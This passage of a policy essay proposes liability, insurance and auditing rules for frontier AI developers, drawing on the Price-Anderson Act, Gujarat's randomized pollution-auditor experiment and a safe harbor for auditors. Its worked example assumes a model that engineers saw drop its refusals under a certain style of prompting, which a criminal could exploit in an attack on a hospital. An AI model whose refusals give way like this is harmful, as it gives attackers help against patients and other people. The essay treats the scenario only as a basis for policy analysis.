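The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owners of American nuclear reactors can owe the public after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the limit equals the insurance available to the industry. Each site must carry $500 million in private coverage. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two sources together provide $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Congress would have to decide whether to pay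 for anything beyond that.

In return, the owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release. The act also makes money available quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no later American accident has cost more.

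A much larger accident could leave victims without full compensation. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

The usual objection to such a cap is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* argues that an owner who spends $15 million on a filter for a reactor's vents would not save "even a nickel" on insurance. A discount would not help much, because the average premium for a single-reactor site was only about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if insurance were free, the savings would take almost 14 years to cover the filter.

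Insurers can also influence safety through inspections and membership requirements. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, says that nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. The industry's own mutual insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the utility's two top executives had ignored, which led to both executives being fired. Plant owners also have a reason to watch each other, since an accident at one plant can cost all of them money.

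Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, with strict liability up to a cap and compulsory insurance. A cap well above what a developer could pay would do little to encourage carelessness, because the developer's assets already limit what it can lose. The arrangement is a good answer to the judgment-proof problem if insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. The nuclear record doesn't settle whether they can, because the federal government also licenses and inspects reactors.

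Trout (2025) is more cautious in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs the carelessness that coverage encourages. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends compulsory coverage only for catastrophic risks from a few major developers, and would bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". For example, they could dispute whether a criminal would have managed the hospital attack without the model.

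The act also combines a shield and a penalty very directly. The Department of Energy can pay everything its nuclear contractors owe after an accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules. Contractors' employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. A contractor therefore has a reason to follow the rules even though the government would pay the victims.

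### Auditors who do not depend on their clients

Many of these arrangements rely on inspectors or auditors, and a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it usually cost to collect and analyze the samples, so some auditors were probably skipping the sampling.

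Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group of 240 continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the system changed for two years:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
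- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, on unannounced visits usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, plants chose their own auditors, who often reported false readings. The researchers found 59% of these plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the auditors had reported only 7%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

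Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

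The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant was only slightly over a limit, the regulator usually sent a letter or a citation. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. Honest audits therefore mattered most to the worst violators, which risked being shut down or losing power. An honest audit of an AI developer might change little if the worst consequence were a $1 million fine.

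The experiment tested the changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference in pollution, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if auditors began to collude with the people who recheck their work. They estimate very roughly that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

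In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, and the plants pay the fixed fee. A firm can therefore pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price.

### A safe harbor for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommends a safe harbor for the people who test models, not the companies that build them. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so they may turn down the riskiest models for fear that a developer will sue over an honest report that hurts its share price. Independent researchers can also lose their accounts if their tests break a developer's terms of service.

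The proposal would protect both groups from lawsuits and account closures if they test in good faith under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, do not take or misuse sensitive information, and break no other laws. They would have to show that they had met these conditions, and a court could settle any dispute. Developers could offer much of this protection now by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate.

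The proposal rules out blanket immunity and any arrangement in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm the audit was supposed to cover. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves the model with the hospital flaw. If the auditor had immunity and the developer had a shield for passing the audit, the injured patient could recover nothing from either.

This safe harbor would bring in people who have less reason than the developer to avoid finding problems. It would not make the developer fix those problems, so it needs to be combined with a penalty or ordinary liability.

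### What a drafter has to decide

The drafter of a safe harbor must first decide whether to protect developers from fines, from lawsuits, or only from having their reports used as evidence. Waiving a fine does not reduce victims' compensation. If developers worry more about lawsuits, the drafter can bar plaintiffs from using a report to prove negligence. Federal courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, which plaintiffs cannot use to prove that the defendant was negligent. Plaintiffs would lose one piece of evidence but could still get the developer's logs and test results. Blocking their lawsuits would remove much of the developer's reason to fix the hazard.

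The safest condition for protection is a repair that an outsider has checked, or proof that the flaw was never there. A written policy is not enough, since Cox had one that its staff ignored. Requiring a search for flaws is better, but a developer could find a flaw and release the model anyway. Aviation's protection for near misses is a better model here than the EPA's policy, which excludes serious dangers and problems found through required monitoring.

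Deadlines for disclosure are hard to set. If the deadline runs from when a developer confirms a flaw, the developer has a reason not to confirm it, but if it runs from the first suspicion, the regulator may receive many false alarms. One solution is to require a brief notice within days and the test results later. To discourage developers from reporting trivial flaws strategically, the protection should cover only the reported flaw, and reporting it should not lead to fewer inspections.

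A good way to pay auditors is the one used in Gujarat, with the developer paying a fixed fee and the regulator choosing the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers or through an industry levy, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. They describe a related problem at Boeing, where 39% of the employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the FAA perceived undue pressure from management, according to internal surveys. Random assignment will be harder in AI, which has few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works, as seems likely with frontier developers.

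A developer that acts recklessly or conceals what it finds should lose the protection. But a broad exception for recklessness can punish a developer for noticing a flaw, as the one in the Illinois shield would have. The law could instead specify that a developer loses its protection if it releases a model with a known flaw or hides what it found. Concealment also needs its own penalty, like the one for false reports in the Cruise case.

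The simplest way to compensate victims is to leave their claims intact. If a legislature caps liability, it can require insurance up to the cap, as the Price-Anderson Act does, and decide in advance who pays for losses above it.

### One clause in three cases

A clause based on these choices might read as follows:

1. Before releasing a model, a developer must run the tests on the agency's list and investigate any sign of a dangerous flaw that a reasonable developer would take seriously.
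2. The developer must notify the agency within seven days of noticing such a sign. It may not release the model until an auditor assigned by the agency confirms that the flaw is absent or repaired.
3. A developer that does all this owes no fine for the flaw, and nobody may use its notice in court to prove carelessness.
4. A developer that reports late, but before anyone else discovers the flaw, must repair it and pay $10 million plus whatever it earned by releasing the model early.
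5. A developer that hides a flaw, or fails to test or investigate, must pay $100 million plus those earnings.
6. Nothing in this clause limits an injured person's right to compensation.

Suppose the costs are the same as in the earlier worked example: a test costs $2 million, a repair costs $30 million, and a developer that leaves a flaw in place expects to pay $20 million in damages. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the flaw is real, since the two engineers have seen the model drop its refusals twice.

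**The developer reports promptly.** It notifies the agency, tests the model and repairs any flaw, which costs $17 million on average. It owes no fine but may miss its release date. If a criminal gets around the repair and the patient is injured, she can still sue. She can use the test results to prove carelessness, but not the notice.

**The developer reports late.** It tests the model, confirms the flaw and releases the model on schedule, then reconsiders two months later. Leaving aside its earnings from that release, reporting now would cost $40 million, with $10 million for the fine and $30 million for the repair. If there is a 30% chance that somebody exposes the flaw, staying silent would cost an average of $50 million, with $20 million in future damages and an expected fine of $30 million, so the developer reports.

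Earnings from the early release can reverse this result. If they were $20 million, reporting would cost $60 million and silence $56 million, so the developer would keep quiet. The EPA's policy has the same weakness. But letting late reporters keep their earnings would allow a developer to plan an early release, earn $20 million and pay the $10 million fine. Raising the fine for concealment to $150 million would make reporting cost less than silence in this example, because silence would then cost $71 million.

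If the developer never tests, its expected damages are $10 million. If the agency catches one in ten failures to test, the expected fine adds another $10 million, bringing the total to $20 million. Testing and repairing costs $17 million, so the clause barely makes testing worthwhile. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, never testing would cost only $10.1 million.

Even under the clause, a developer that could earn more than about $3.3 million by releasing on time would skip the test. If an auditor working inside the company doubled the chance of detection to 20%, that threshold would rise to about $16 million.

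The patient would have a harder case against this developer, because there would be no test results showing what it could have found. The clause might help her, since courts in many states treat breaking a safety law as negligence or as evidence of it. But if the engineers had never noticed anything, the developer would only have had to run the tests on the agency's list, which might not include their style of prompting.
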